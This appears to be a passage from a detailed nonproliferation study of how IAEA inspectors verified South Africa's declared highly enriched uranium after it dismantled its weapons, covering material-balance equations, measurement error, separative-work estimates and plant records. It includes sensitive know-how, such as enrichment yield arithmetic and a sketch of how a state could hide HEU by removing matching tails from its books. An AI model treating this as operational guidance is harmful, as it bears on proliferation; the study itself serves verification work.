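The IAEA reported to its members that the team had found no evidence that South Africa's list of nuclear facilities and other locations, or its inventory of nuclear material, was incomplete. The agency added that it had no other information suggesting undeclared facilities or material, and that South Africa had let the team visit every place it asked to see.

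An "apparent discrepancy" at both the pilot and semi-commercial enrichment plants complicated the second conclusion. The team found the discrepancies when it compared the uranium-235 entering each plant with the uranium-235 leaving it. The IAEA thought poor accounting might explain them, because the AEC had never measured its depleted uranium carefully. The pilot plant's other records were consistent with one another and with the amount of enriched uranium South Africa said it had made.

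The discrepancies appear in the body of the report, but the general conclusions mention only the difficulty of evaluating fifteen years of old data and the quality of the accounts. A delegate who read only the last two pages could have missed that neither plant's balance had closed. The IAEA General Conference took note of the report at its session that year.

The report also made no reference to indications of a weapons programme, as the Belfer Center chapter points out, even though a programme was the most obvious inference from the inventory. According to Albright, inspectors had suspected one soon after they began work. The agency's confidentiality rules and South Africa's insistence on them can explain part of this omission. The wording of the request can explain more, because member states had asked Blix about material and installations. The IAEA did at least attribute the stories about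 Building 5000 and Vastrap to the officials who had told them, without endorsing them.

### Was the IAEA wrong?

The Circle facility, where Armscor had built its weapons, is absent from the report. South Africa had not declared it, and the team had not visited it.

This omission did not invalidate the conclusion about nuclear material. Armscor had returned its HEU to the AEC before the safeguards agreement took effect, so the metal was already in the inventory. The return also made the Circle facility hard to detect from the accounts. The team compared the HEU that the AEC said it had sent to its conversion and fuel plants with the HEU it held in 1991, allowing for what it had used. Metal that had spent several years at Armscor before being returned left no gap between these figures. Later investigation upheld the inventory and greatly reduced both discrepancies.

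The conclusion about facilities is harder to assess. To decontaminate the Circle facility, Armscor had workers take out walls and break up the concrete floor in the main uranium area. An Armscor official told Albright that they wanted the room clean enough to plausibly deny that the programme had existed. Albright thought the treaty required South Africa to declare only the facilities it had when it signed, so it did not have to list Building 5000. A similar argument covers the Circle facility from September 1991, although some HEU was still there when South Africa joined the NPT in July.

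So the IAEA's statement was literally true, but it gave little assurance that the team had seen everything. Inspectors could visit any place they asked to see, but they had to know it existed. They found Building 5000 and Vastrap because foreign governments knew about them. No foreign government seems to have known what the Circle facility was, and the team did not ask to go there. The finding on uranium had stronger evidence behind it, because a plant that makes HEU leaves production records even if nobody knows where the metal went.

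### Whether South Africa had a duty to tell

Stumpf argued that South Africa had no duty to reveal its dismantled weapons. He said that the treaty applied only from the day a state joined, and that the General Conference's request for information about nuclear material and facilities did not cover programmes that had ended before accession.

The agency's own officials accepted much of this. Baeckmann and colleagues wrote that South Africa did not have to state what its HEU had been for. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, agrees that it did not have to declare the material's source or purpose.

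But having no duty to volunteer information did not entitle officials to mislead inspectors who asked. At Building 5000 and Vastrap, the inspectors had already found the right places, and the officials who accompanied them gave innocent explanations. Baeckmann and colleagues write that these officials were very willing to arrange access but claimed not to know exactly what had gone on there. Some may have been telling the truth, because the programme had been so secret that an Air Force officer or a young AEC engineer could easily have known nothing about it. The AEC's leadership did not have this excuse, since its head, Stumpf, had chaired the committee that supervised the dismantling.

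The explanations are also hard to reconcile with the policy of full transparency that Stumpf says South Africa had accepted even before it joined the treaty. He summarised the government's invitation to the IAEA as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". The government gave inspectors unusually generous access but did not offer the information that would have helped them use it.

South Africa's silence about the weapons programme delayed the inspectors and left them with less evidence, though it probably did not change the amount of HEU they counted. If they had known about Armscor in 1991, they could have compared its records with the AEC's straight away instead of waiting until 1993. Albright reports that South Africa began destroying many weapon components, drawings and photographs in 1992. An earlier disclosure would have let inspectors examine more of these items first.

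Stumpf complained that the completeness investigation had brought "a lot of unnecessary international pressure", which might have derailed the process in other circumstances. A government under attack at home could have withdrawn its cooperation, but without pressure it might have kept the programme secret. Several people at Armscor did not believe anyone would ever reveal it.

### What led to the admission

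In 1990 officials planned to admit that South Africa had made highly enriched uranium (HEU) but deny that it had made weapons. Declaring the HEU made the denial difficult to sustain, because the inventory included a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal, stored at Pelindaba, and inspectors wondered what it was for.

South Africa could cite one civilian use for its HEU, because the SAFARI-1 research reactor ran on it and the AEC had made some of its metal into reactor fuel. But the stock was too large for that use. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the United States had supplied the reactor with about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade fuel over ten years. At that rate, several hundred kilograms would have lasted for decades. Perricos said that nobody makes so much HEU just to fuel such a reactor. In 1995 Baeckmann and colleagues wrote that the stock pointed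 to an abandoned weapons programme or, less probably, to preparations for one that South Africa had dropped before it began.

The IAEA could not publish its suspicions, but information about the inspections began to leak at once. Journalists first reported that the stockpile existed, and later estimated its size and described the old weapons buildings at Pelindaba. Some reports in late 1992 expressed concern that an ANC government might pass weapons-grade uranium to Libya, Cuba, Iran or the Palestine Liberation Organization to repay political debts.

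The ANC wanted to know what the existing government was hiding. Its members argued that joining the NPT was not enough, since Iraq and North Korea had joined too. In late 1992 the ANC stepped up its efforts to uncover the programme and alleged that the government might have kept some weapon-grade material from the inspectors. De Klerk told Parliament on 24 March 1993 that such accusations were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign".

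Foreign intelligence added to the pressure by leading inspectors to places that the government had not listed. South African officials could tell from each request to visit one that the IAEA had sources other than the AEC. The intelligence did not expose the Circle facility or produce a public account of the arsenal.

It is unclear how much longer the government could have stayed silent. Perricos was relieved that it confessed, "because otherwise we would have to say it". His recollection calls for some caution, because the agency had reported to its members six months earlier without raising the subject. Kelley thinks instead that the government confessed when it did because it expected elections and the end of apartheid, and wanted outsiders to confirm the dismantling and leave a clear record before it lost power. It plausibly wanted outside confirmation, but a government that wanted a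 clear record would hardly have ordered the programme's documents destroyed a week before the speech.

De Klerk's explanation best fits the sequence of events. The declared metal gave inspectors grounds for suspicion, leaks made those suspicions public, and the ANC turned them into a political problem that the government could no longer answer by citing its NPT membership. The IAEA also kept returning because of the unexplained discrepancies, and two members of its team were at Pelindaba trying to account for them on the day of the speech. Baeckmann and colleagues wrote that the timing was no coincidence, but they did not explain who had arranged it.

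## Balancing the uranium that went in against what came out

On the day of de Klerk's speech, two inspectors at Pelindaba were trying to explain a gap in the pilot plant's uranium-235 balance. Either HEU was missing or someone had measured the uranium badly.

The IAEA left the numbers out of its reports. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked out a public version of the balance in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994). He relied mainly on figures that Stumpf had released in a talk in Washington in July 1993. He did not name his sources for the total mass of the tails.

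### The two equations

The first equation covers all the uranium, whatever its isotope:

F = H + L + T

F is the mass of uranium fed into the plant, H the mass of HEU it produced, L the mass of LEU and T the mass of tails, all in kilograms. The second equation counts only the uranium-235:

f × F = h × H + ℓ × L + t × T

The lowercase letters are assays, the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream. For natural uranium, f is 0.00711, or 0.711 per cent. The inspectors wanted to know h × H, the mass of uranium-235 in the HEU.

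The feed drops out if H + L + T takes the place of F in the second equation:

f × (H + L + T) = h × H + ℓ × L + t × T

Collecting the HEU terms on the left gives:

(h − f) × H = (f − t) × T − (ℓ − f) × L

Multiplying both sides by h/(h − f) then gives the uranium-235 in the HEU:

h × H = h/(h − f) × ((f − t) × T − (ℓ − f) × L)

The main term is (f − t) × T. A kilogram of natural uranium contains 7.11 grams of uranium-235, so if a kilogram of tails contains only 4.56 grams, the other 2.55 grams must have gone into an enriched product. Multiplying 2.55 grams by the kilograms of tails gives the total uranium-235 that the plant moved out of the tails, and the LEU term subtracts the part that went into reactor fuel. The fraction h/(h − f), which is 1.008 for HEU enriched to 90 per cent, is a small correction for the natural uranium-235 that the HEU would have contained anyway.

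### From 945 kilograms to 752

The AEC put the average tails assay at 0.456 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Cochran's figure for the tails was 370,643 kilograms. Without the small correction, the calculation is:

370,643 × (0.00711 − 0.00456) = 945 kilograms of uranium-235

This is an upper limit because it assumes that all the tails came from making HEU for weapons, when some came from other work. Before an enrichment plant can deliver HEU, it has to fill with uranium and build up the full range of enrichment from one end to the other, and it discharges tails throughout. The pilot plant went through this start-up twice, taking ten months in 1977 and fifteen months after a 1979 accident in which it lost much of its gas. Cochran did not know how much of that time the operators had spent on repairs and adjustments, and assumed seven months of actual start-up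 each time. The plant also produced tails when it made reactor fuel, including during six months' work for Koeberg. The table shows how Cochran divided the tails.

| Purpose | Estimated product | Uranium-235 in product (kg) | Tails (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the plant at start-up | None | None | 37,000 |
| SAFARI-1 fuel | 80 kg at 45% | 36 | 13,900 |
| Koeberg test fuel | 2,480 kg at 3.25% | 81 | 24,700 |
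| HEU for weapons | 843 kg at 90% | 758 | 295,000 |

The last row accounts for 79.6 per cent of the tails, and 79.6 per cent of 945 kilograms is 752 kilograms. The table has 758 kilograms because it includes the small correction.

The division rests on a good deal of guesswork. In an October 1993 draft, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1993) allowed only 15,000 kilograms of tails for start-up and assumed the plant made LEU for eleven months instead of six. Correcting the first assumption lowered the estimate for weapons, and correcting the second happened to raise it by nearly the same amount, so the estimate changed only from 748 to 752 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran's stated margin of error on the HEU more than doubled between the two versions, from 22 to 52 kilograms.

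### How a small error in the tails becomes a large one in the HEU

The standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points is 15.6 per cent of the tails assay, a tolerable error for estimating how much uranium-235 was in the tails. The inspectors, however, needed the difference between the feed and tails assays, which is only 0.255 percentage points, and 0.071 is 28 per cent of that. The whole error also falls on the HEU made for weapons, which accounts for only about four-fifths of the tails, so the error rises to about 35 per cent of the weapons HEU.

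In kilograms, one standard deviation is:

370,643 × 0.00071 = 263 kilograms of uranium-235

The other possible errors are much smaller. If the mass of the tails were wrong by 1 per cent, the answer would change by about 9 kilograms. Natural uranium has almost the same assay everywhere, and an error of 0.001 percentage points in that assay would change the answer by about 4 kilograms. An error of 10 per cent in the uranium-235 in the Koeberg fuel would change it by about 8 kilograms. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so all three together would raise the total uncertainty from 263 kilograms by less than half a kilogram. The AEC had already measured the HEU and the LEU precisely, and better measurements of either would have made almost no difference to the total uncertainty.

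One significant quantity of uranium-235, 25 kilograms, spread through 370,643 kilograms of tails would change their assay by less than 0.007 percentage points. To reduce the standard deviation to one significant quantity, the AEC would have needed to know the average assay to within 1.5 per cent of its value, about ten times more precisely than it did.

### 526 kilograms or 256?

The AEC announced that the uncertainty in the uranium-235 calculated for the HEU was 526 kilograms, at two standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value should lie within two standard deviations of the estimate about 95 per cent of the time. Cochran used the AEC's figure in the main text but gave it as 256 kilograms in the abstract.

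The AEC's figure is right. The published assay error and the mass of the tails give two standard deviations of 526 kilograms, which is twice 263. Working backwards from 526 kilograms, Cochran calculated that there must have been 367,000 kilograms of tails, within 1 per cent of the figure from the unnamed sources. If two standard deviations were only 256 kilograms, the same method would give about 179,000 kilograms of tails, less than half the actual amount.

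The 256 is probably a slip. It has the same digits as 526, but it is also close to one standard deviation. Both versions of the paper give it as an unlabelled margin of error on the uranium-235 estimate, and only the published abstract labels it "two standard deviation". A reader who relied on the abstract would think the balance twice as precise as it was.

The figure of 526 kilograms assumes that all the cylinders shared the same assay error, because it comes from multiplying that error by the whole mass of tails. If the AEC had instead made separate errors in hundreds of cylinders, some too high and some too low, they would largely have cancelled out and the total uncertainty would have been much smaller. The published figures do not show which kind of error it was.

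### The size of the gap

The AEC never published the discrepancy. It said only that the 526 kilograms was more than five times the "actual discrepancy", which means the discrepancy was less than 105 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran reasoned that the AEC would have said "more than six times" if it could, and so put the lower limit at 88 kilograms. That lower limit depends on a guess about how an official would choose to word the statement.

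Cochran also inferred that the calculated amount of HEU was larger than the amount South Africa declared, since the opposite result would not have led to press reports about missing material. Baeckmann and colleagues later confirmed that inspectors could have interpreted the discrepancy as uranium-235 missing from the inventory.

A gap of 88 to 105 kilograms, about four significant quantities, is alarming for a safeguards agency. The first South African device contained roughly 55 kilograms of HEU enriched to about 80 per cent, or 44 kilograms of uranium-235, so the gap matched the uranium-235 in at least two such devices.

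The gap, however, was only about 0.4 standard deviations. With errors of this size, a gap at least as large would appear about seven times in ten even if the declaration were honest. An average tails assay of 0.48 per cent instead of 0.456 would have closed it.

By the same arithmetic, the balance could prove little in South Africa's favour. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) estimates that the weapons programme received HEU containing about 418 kilograms of uranium-235. If South Africa had left all of it out of the declaration, the expected gap would still have been smaller than 526 kilograms, so the balance alone could not have shown with the usual 95 per cent confidence that an entire arsenal's worth of uranium was missing.

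### Why nobody had measured the tails properly

The plant's managers accounted for the enriched product by methods that met the safeguards standards of the time. But IAEA inspectors found that the plant had never had a formal programme to check its measurements of the depleted uranium, or tails. The AEC attributed this to the material's low financial value. The explanation is believable, since the AEC had no use for most of the tails and had never expected an inspector to ask about them. However, the tails contained more of the plant's uranium-235 than everything else put together. At 0.456 per cent uranium-235, the 370,643 kilograms of tails contained about 1,690 kilograms of the isotope, more than twice as much as Cochran calculated for the weapons HEU.

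The way the AEC stored the tails made it hard to correct the omission later. Tails leave an enrichment plant as uranium hexafluoride, a gas in the plant that becomes solid at room temperature. According to Cochran, the AEC filled each cylinder in stages, typically leaving five or six layers inside. The tails assay had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the plant's life, so the layers in one cylinder could differ a good deal, and a sample from the top might not represent the rest. Melting and mixing the contents before sampling would have solved this, but Stumpf acknowledged that the AEC had not done so, and had not analysed the cylinders accurately enough for safeguards.

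The sources also disagree about the number of cylinders. Stumpf wrote of more than 270 and Cochran of some 600. Neither explains the difference, though "more than 270" does not strictly rule out 600. The balance depends only on the total mass, so the disagreement matters only for how much work a new measurement would have involved. The average cylinder held about 1,400 kilograms of uranium by Stumpf's count, or about 600 kilograms by Cochran's.

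South Africa offered to measure the tails again, and Cochran urged the IAEA or the United States to accept. The AEC expected a better measurement to raise the assay and so show that the missing uranium-235 was "in the tails". Cochran objected that, statistically, the new figure could just as easily be lower and widen the gap. That is true for someone who gives South Africa's declaration no weight, but anyone who thought the declaration probably honest had some reason to expect a higher assay. Several omissions from the equations also made the calculated HEU too high.

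### What the simple equations leave out

Cochran's equations assume that all the uranium left the plant as HEU, LEU or tails. In practice some escaped, some reacted with the equipment, and some collected in filters and traps. If W is the mass of uranium lost or held back in these ways and w its assay, the equation for the HEU becomes:

(h − f) × H = (f − t) × T − (ℓ − f) × L − (w − f) × W

Where the lost uranium was richer than natural uranium, leaving it out of the balance overstates the HEU total. That would create a gap in the same direction as the one the inspectors found. Cochran's start-up allowance partly corrects for this because it includes uranium that filled the plant and never emerged as product, but it is a rough estimate based on months of operation.

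The plant lost a considerable amount of uranium. In August 1979 the uranium hexafluoride reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, causing what Stumpf called a massive loss of gas. He listed such losses, along with the feed and the tails, among the things that made the HEU output so hard to verify. The AEC gave the inspectors technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials. The AEC had lacked suitable instruments to measure the uranium inside the equipment while the plant was running.

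Treating all the feed as natural uranium also inflates the calculated HEU. For a short period the operators fed the plant with depleted uranium, which contains less than 0.711 per cent uranium-235, so the calculation includes uranium-235 that the plant never received. The IAEA did not publish how much depleted uranium was involved, so the effect could have been anything from trivial to significant.

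### How the gap shrank

Members of the IAEA team made four more visits to South Africa between September 1992 and September 1993. They concentrated on the pilot plant because it had made the HEU, and left the semi-commercial plant's discrepancy for later. They went back through the records of particular operating periods, and of the shutdowns between them, with AEC officials. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the explanations it obtained had substantially reduced the gap.

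Baeckmann and colleagues considered the most useful records to be those of the HEU that the AEC recovered after the plant closed. When workers dismantled and cleaned the equipment, they found HEU that had never left it as finished product. Each kilogram they recovered added to the known inventory of uranium-235 and reduced the amount unaccounted for.

According to Albright's later figures, about 237 kilograms of HEU left the plant in filters and powders, from which the AEC had to recover the uranium. South Africa had already counted this material, which contained about 99 kilograms of uranium-235, in 1991. Another 72 kilograms of HEU, containing 30 kilograms of uranium-235, entered the accounts between the 1991 declaration and 1994 or 1995. The addition included scrap, powders, filters and deposits from cold traps, which freeze uranium out of the gas, as well as corrections to earlier estimates.

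Thirty kilograms would close roughly a third of the gap Cochran inferred. Some of it may have entered the accounts after the IAEA reported in September 1993, so the full amount cannot be subtracted from that gap. The rest of the reduction must have come from other corrections, such as better figures for losses or for periods of unusual operation. The IAEA did not publish a breakdown or say how large the remaining gap was.

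In the conversations recorded for PNNL, Perricos said that the AEC kept thousands of waste drums on a hill, containing discarded filters and uranium deposits at various enrichments. Inspectors wanted to measure some of the drums and roughly estimate the total so that they could close the material balance. A proper random sample meant reaching drums in the back rows, and there were cobras among them.

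### What "consistent with the uranium feed" means

In its September 1993 report, the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of uranium-235 in the pilot plant's HEU, LEU and depleted uranium was consistent with the amount in the feed, "having regard to the uncertainties normally associated with data of this nature". In other words, measurement error could explain the remaining difference.

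The IAEA did not claim that the difference was zero or smaller than one significant quantity. It also gave no figure for the uncertainty, so a reader cannot tell how much missing HEU the balance could have detected. The strength of a finding of consistency depends on the quality of the measurements, which cannot be judged from the wording.

By the AEC's published figures, the balance was already consistent with the feed in 1992, because the gap of about 100 kilograms was far smaller than the uncertainty of 526 kilograms. The inspectors worked for another year and traced part of the gap to specific, documented quantities of uranium. A diversion would not have left such records, so each explanation made it less likely that hidden HEU accounted for the gap.

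The balance had another weakness that better assays would not have fixed. It could reveal missing HEU only if the matching tails were still in the accounts. Each kilogram of uranium-235 in HEU leaves behind about 390 kilograms of tails, so a state hiding one significant quantity could also remove about 10 tonnes of tails from its books, along with the natural uranium that had produced them. The remaining figures would still balance. In South Africa, 10 tonnes was less than 3 per cent of the total, or between 7 and 16 cylinders, depending on whose count is right.

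Anyone attempting this would also have had to falsify the feed records, the product records and the plant's daily logs consistently, because the inspectors had found that they agreed. The withheld shipping documents made the feed harder to check, because some of the natural uranium used before 1979 was imported. Partly for this reason, the team also used the operating records to estimate how much HEU the plant could have made, a test that did not depend on the tails.

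### Outside estimates of the HEU

South Africa has not published the total. The AEC argued that doing so would not help non-proliferation, because it stored all the material in one place. Cochran replied that the government had already admitted having enough for at least six bombs, so there was little point in hiding how much more it had. Outsiders' estimates range from about 400 to almost 1,000 kilograms, mostly because they include different things.

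| Estimate | What it counts | HEU (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 1994, calculated production | HEU for weapons, as if all at 90% | 843 ± 52 | 758 ± 47 |
| Cochran, 1994, inferred declaration | The same, minus the discrepancy | 735 ± 53 | 662 ± 49 |
| Institute for Science and International Security, 1994 | Only uranium enriched above 80% | About 400 | Not given |
| Albright, 2015, as declared in 1991 | All HEU produced | 921 | 647 |
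| Albright, 2015, with later additions | All HEU produced | 993 | 677 |

Cochran's best-known figure is 735 kilograms, which the abstract presents as the amount South Africa produced. In the main text, however, it is the amount South Africa had presumably declared, which Cochran obtained by calculating production from the tails and subtracting the discrepancy. Using it as an estimate of production assumes that the discrepancy was only a measurement error, which is what the balance was meant to test.

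The margin of 53 kilograms covers the guesses about start-up and reactor fuel and the range of the discrepancy, but not the error in the tails assay. Leaving out that error is defensible when estimating the declared amount, since the AEC presumably used the same average assay in its own calculation. An estimate of what the plant actually made must include it, and one standard deviation is then nearly 300 kilograms of HEU at 90 per cent.

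Albright put the total at 993 kilograms of HEU, with an average enrichment of only 68 per cent. Technical problems at the plant had left South Africa with a lot of HEU below weapon grade. Cochran's total of 735 kilograms contains almost the same amount of uranium-235, but it is lower because Cochran converted all the HEU to the equivalent amount at 90 per cent.

Without the material added after 1991, Albright's list contains 647 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran's method, applied to the 752 kilograms, had put the declared amount between 647 and 664. The agreement is impressive for a figure derived from an official's remark about "over five times", but it is partly luck, because Albright's total includes all the HEU assigned to SAFARI-1, while Cochran had set aside 36 kilograms of uranium-235 for the reactor. Adding this back brings Cochran's estimate close to 700 kilograms, about 50 above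 Albright's figure and roughly at the edge of Cochran's stated margin.

The agreement between Albright's and Cochran's estimates does not show that South Africa's declaration was complete. Albright's figures appear to rest largely on what South Africa told the IAEA, and Cochran was trying to infer the same declaration. If South Africa had hidden some HEU, both could have arrived at the same wrong total.

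The 1994 estimate of 400 kilograms, from Albright's report for the Institute for Science and International Security, includes only uranium enriched above 80 per cent. That explains most of the difference from the other totals, but the figure still looks low beside Albright's later ones. By the 2015 account, the weapons programme received 478 kilograms of HEU with an average enrichment of 87.4 per cent. The AEC used another 92 kilograms at 90 per cent to enrich imported reactor fuel, which brings the total to about 570. At the end of the programme, the seven weapon cores, including the one for the unfinished device, contained a total of about 385 kilograms. The 1994 figure is close to that amount, and may have described the uranium in the weapons better than the plant's total output.

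Albright's total also makes the inspectors' task look harder than the 1994 estimate did, because one significant quantity is less than 4 per cent of 677 kilograms of uranium-235, about half the share the earlier figure implied.

The official figures remain secret. Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) reports that the minister responsible for mineral resources confirmed in August 2024 that South Africa still had a uranium stockpile and had declared it to the IAEA, but said its enrichment level was classified.

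## Estimating from operating records how much the plant could have made

The AEC had measured its tails so poorly that a large amount of HEU could have been missing without a detectable discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance. So the inspectors also estimated how much HEU the pilot plant could have produced in its fifteen years of operation. If that was much more than South Africa had declared, the AEC would have to show why the plant had made less.

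Rich Hooper, who led the IAEA's assessment of the enrichment plants, worked out the capacity estimate. In the conversations recorded for PNNL, he recalled that a uranium-235 balance had been impossible because almost all the material was in the tails. The IAEA's 1993 report was more favorable to the balance, listing it and the capacity estimate as separate findings in nearly the same cautious words. Hooper's view fits the published errors better, so much of the argument that the declaration was complete had to depend on the capacity estimate.

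### Separative work

Engineers measure how much enrichment a plant performs in separative work units (SWU). The weight of the product alone would be a poor measure, because a kilogram of HEU takes far more work than a kilogram of reactor fuel, and the work also depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the tails. The calculation starts by giving each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its assay x:

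V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The value is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches either pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters it. In the symbols of the uranium-235 balance:

SWU = H × V(h) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

The table applies this to one kilogram of HEU enriched to 90 per cent, made from natural uranium with the pilot plant's average tails assay.

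| Stream | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | Value per kg | Mass × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 1 | 90% | 1.758 | 1.8 |
| Tails | 350.15 | 0.456% | 5.337 | 1,868.7 |
| Feed | 351.15 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 1,709.7 |

Adding the first two results and subtracting the third gives about 161 SWU. A plant that performs 10,000 SWU a year can therefore make about 62 kilograms of this HEU a year, roughly enough for one South African weapon.

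This calculation also depends on the tails assay, but an error in the assay affects the result much less than it does in the balance. If the true average were one standard deviation above or below 0.456 per cent, the yield from 10,000 SWU would change by about 7 per cent, to 58 or 66 kilograms. In the balance, the same error changed the calculated uranium-235 by 28 per cent.

### What the design figures allow

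An outsider can make a rough estimate from the plant's design and operating dates. The table uses dates that Cochran compiled, mostly from Stumpf's talk in Washington.

| Period | State of the plant | Months |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1974 to March 1977 | Stages entering service | 27 |
| March 1977 to January 1978 | Running, but not yet yielding HEU | 10 |
| January 1978 to August 1979 | Producing HEU | 19 |
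| August 1979 to April 1980 | Shut down | 8 |
| April 1980 to July 1981 | Running, but not yet yielding HEU | 15 |
| July 1981 to June 1986 | Producing HEU | 59 |
| June to December 1986 | Producing fuel for Koeberg | 6 |
| December 1986 to February 1990 | Producing HEU | 38 |

The plant ran or stood complete for 155 months. Subtracting the shutdown, the two start-ups and the Koeberg work leaves 116 months of HEU production. The true figure may be a little lower, because the AEC told inspectors that HEU production had ended in November 1989. Cochran also set aside about five months for SAFARI-1 fuel, which leaves roughly 110 months for weapons. At 10,000 SWU a year, the plant could have made about 570 kilograms of HEU enriched to 90 per cent in that time.

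The deduction for SAFARI-1 is doubtful. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the reactor's 45 per cent enriched fuel came from uranium that had collected on filters inside the plant. If so, the operators did not need a separate production run for it, although the plant had still used separative work to enrich it.

The plant's yearly output is a much larger source of uncertainty. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that engineers had designed the plant for 10,000 to 15,000 SWU a year and that improvements later raised its potential to 20,000. At 15,000 SWU a year, the same 110 months would have yielded about 860 kilograms of HEU, and at 20,000 about 1,140. Every extra 1,000 SWU a year adds about 51 kilograms of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. The design figures were therefore enough to rule out production of several tonnes of HEU, but not to confirm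 that South Africa's declaration was complete.

Outside estimates of production also imply different rates. Producing the HEU in Albright's 2015 account and the Koeberg fuel would have taken about 12,500 SWU a year over the months when the plant was delivering product. Cochran estimated a total of 148,880 SWU, or almost 15,000 a year. Both rates are well below the improved plant's potential, so South Africa's declaration was believable only if the plant had performed poorly.

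South African and foreign accounts differ on how well the plant performed. Stumpf (1995) wrote that, apart from one massive loss of gas, it had run very smoothly. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that chemical reactions and the accidental remixing of separated gas had reduced output, and that the plant never reached its design level. The second account fits the large amount of HEU below weapon grade that South Africa later listed. Inspectors needed the plant's daily records to determine how much output it had lost.

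### What each kind of record could establish

In 1992 the IAEA listed the operating records its team had compared for the plant's cascade, the chain of linked stages that gradually enriches the gas in uranium-235. No single record was enough to determine the plant's output, but each narrowed the possible range in a different way.

| Record | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, from 1980 | How much of the machinery could have been running | Whether the running plant was delivering HEU |
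| Availability of the plant, cascade and stages | How many stages could have contributed, and when | How well those stages worked |
| Operating parameters | How much separation the working stages could achieve | How much enriched uranium was lost afterwards |
| Feed register | How much uranium-235 entered the plant | Feed that nobody entered in the register |
| Product register | What operators withdrew, and at what enrichment | Withdrawals that nobody entered |
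| Technical reports on chemical losses | How much enriched uranium could have failed to emerge | Whether losses were really that high |

The electricity figures are valuable because a plant cannot enrich uranium without power. But they give only an upper limit on production, since a plant that is starting up or working badly also uses power. The figures begin too late to cover the 19 months of HEU production before the breakdown, but they cover the remaining 97 months, more than four-fifths of the total.

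Availability records narrow the estimate further. If part of the upper cascade is out of service, the plant may still enrich uranium but be unable to bring it to weapon grade. An inspector who knows only that the plant was running in a given month would overestimate how much HEU it made.

The feed register matters because the figure of 161 SWU assumes that the plant was fed natural uranium. If the operators had started with uranium already enriched to 3.25 per cent, the level used at Koeberg, a kilogram of HEU would have taken only about 66 SWU, and the same plant could have produced more than twice as much. South Africa had suitable material because it had imported LEU outside safeguards in 1981, but the IAEA analysed samples and found no evidence that either enrichment plant had used it as feed. The agency did not say the same about LEU from the semi-commercial plant, but that plant reached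 full operation only in August 1988, eighteen months before the pilot plant closed.

The short period on depleted feed had the opposite effect. The operators had also installed improved separating elements, the parts that do the enriching. A single average rate for all fifteen years would have missed both changes, so Hooper had to reconstruct the plant's operation period by period, using hand calculators. Stumpf wrote that the IAEA spent 21 months comparing the operating records with the declared output.

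### Records that nobody had to keep

When South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991, the AEC's records would have gone back no further than September 1986 if it had kept only the required five years. They would have covered only the last 38 months of HEU production. Inspectors would have had no daily evidence for the first 78 months, two-thirds of the period in which hidden HEU could have been made, including the breakdown and the slow restart.

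South Africa broke no rules by keeping operating records for more than five years, though Perricos joked in the PNNL conversations that the South Africans had luckily not followed the rules. Five years is the minimum, and the rule had not applied to the pilot plant, which had operated outside safeguards all its life.

Luck was only part of the explanation. After the breakdown, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the operators kept the plant running by recording its operation carefully and using the logs to decide when to replace filters, which helps to explain why the records were so full. The logs are also more likely to be accurate, because operators who entered false figures would have risked another breakdown. Luck still mattered, because nobody had planned for an inspector to need the logs years later, and the government left them intact while it was destroying its weapons records.

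### The breakdown of August 1979

The plant enriched uranium by forcing a mixture of uranium hexafluoride and hydrogen into small fixed tubes at high speed. As the gas spun, the slightly heavier uranium-238 tended to move towards the outside. The two gases could react with each other, and one such reaction in August 1979 stopped the plant for eight months.

Stumpf called the reaction catalytic but gave no cause for it. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, drawing on a 1997 book by Albright and colleagues, reports that chemical contamination probably started it. Solid uranium compounds settled out of the gas and collected on the filters, and the more solid there was, the faster it formed. Scientists could not reproduce the effect in the laboratory, so they never properly understood it.

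In the PNNL conversations, Hooper referred to a "radiocatalytic problem with the chlorine", which suggests that chlorine was the contaminant. It might have entered with impure uranium from South Africa's own mines, since the AEC imported natural uranium for the plant only until 1979. But the timing is weak evidence, and none of these three accounts gives the domestic feed as the cause. The accounts are compatible, because contamination could have triggered the reaction that Stumpf described.

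The breakdown gave inspectors a useful test of the records, because a real accident of this size should appear in many places at once. Feed and product entries should stop, availability figures should fall sharply, and technical staff should write reports about the cause. When the plant restarted in April 1980, electricity use should have risen while the product register stayed empty. A forger would have had to get all these entries right, including the details of a chemical process that puzzled the plant's own scientists.

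The restart also needed an explanation because it took 15 months, five more than the first start-up. If the plant had been ready after ten months, it could have produced about 26 kilograms of HEU in the other five, at 10,000 SWU a year. That is almost one significant quantity, and South Africa declared no product for that period.

An outsider could not easily check the fifteen months. The time a cascade needs to build up its full range of enrichment depends partly on how long the gas stays in each stage, which Cochran did not know for this plant. American enrichment experts told him only that it could be quite long. The inspectors, however, could question the people who had restarted the plant and read what they had written at the time.

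The Koeberg work of 1986 offered another such opportunity, because the operators had to reconfigure the plant to draw off LEU and then change it back to produce HEU. The inspectors could compare the registers for those months with the operating conditions, and the recorded product with actual fuel.

In 1992 the IAEA reported that the records agreed with one another, but consistent records can still understate what a plant could have made. The team returned in 1993 to estimate the plant's capacity. It examined many thousands of records, and the AEC gave it copies of several thousand.

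### An estimate made without the answer

Hooper announced his estimate of how much HEU the plant could reasonably have produced before he learned how much South Africa had declared. He called this "an intellectually honest exercise".

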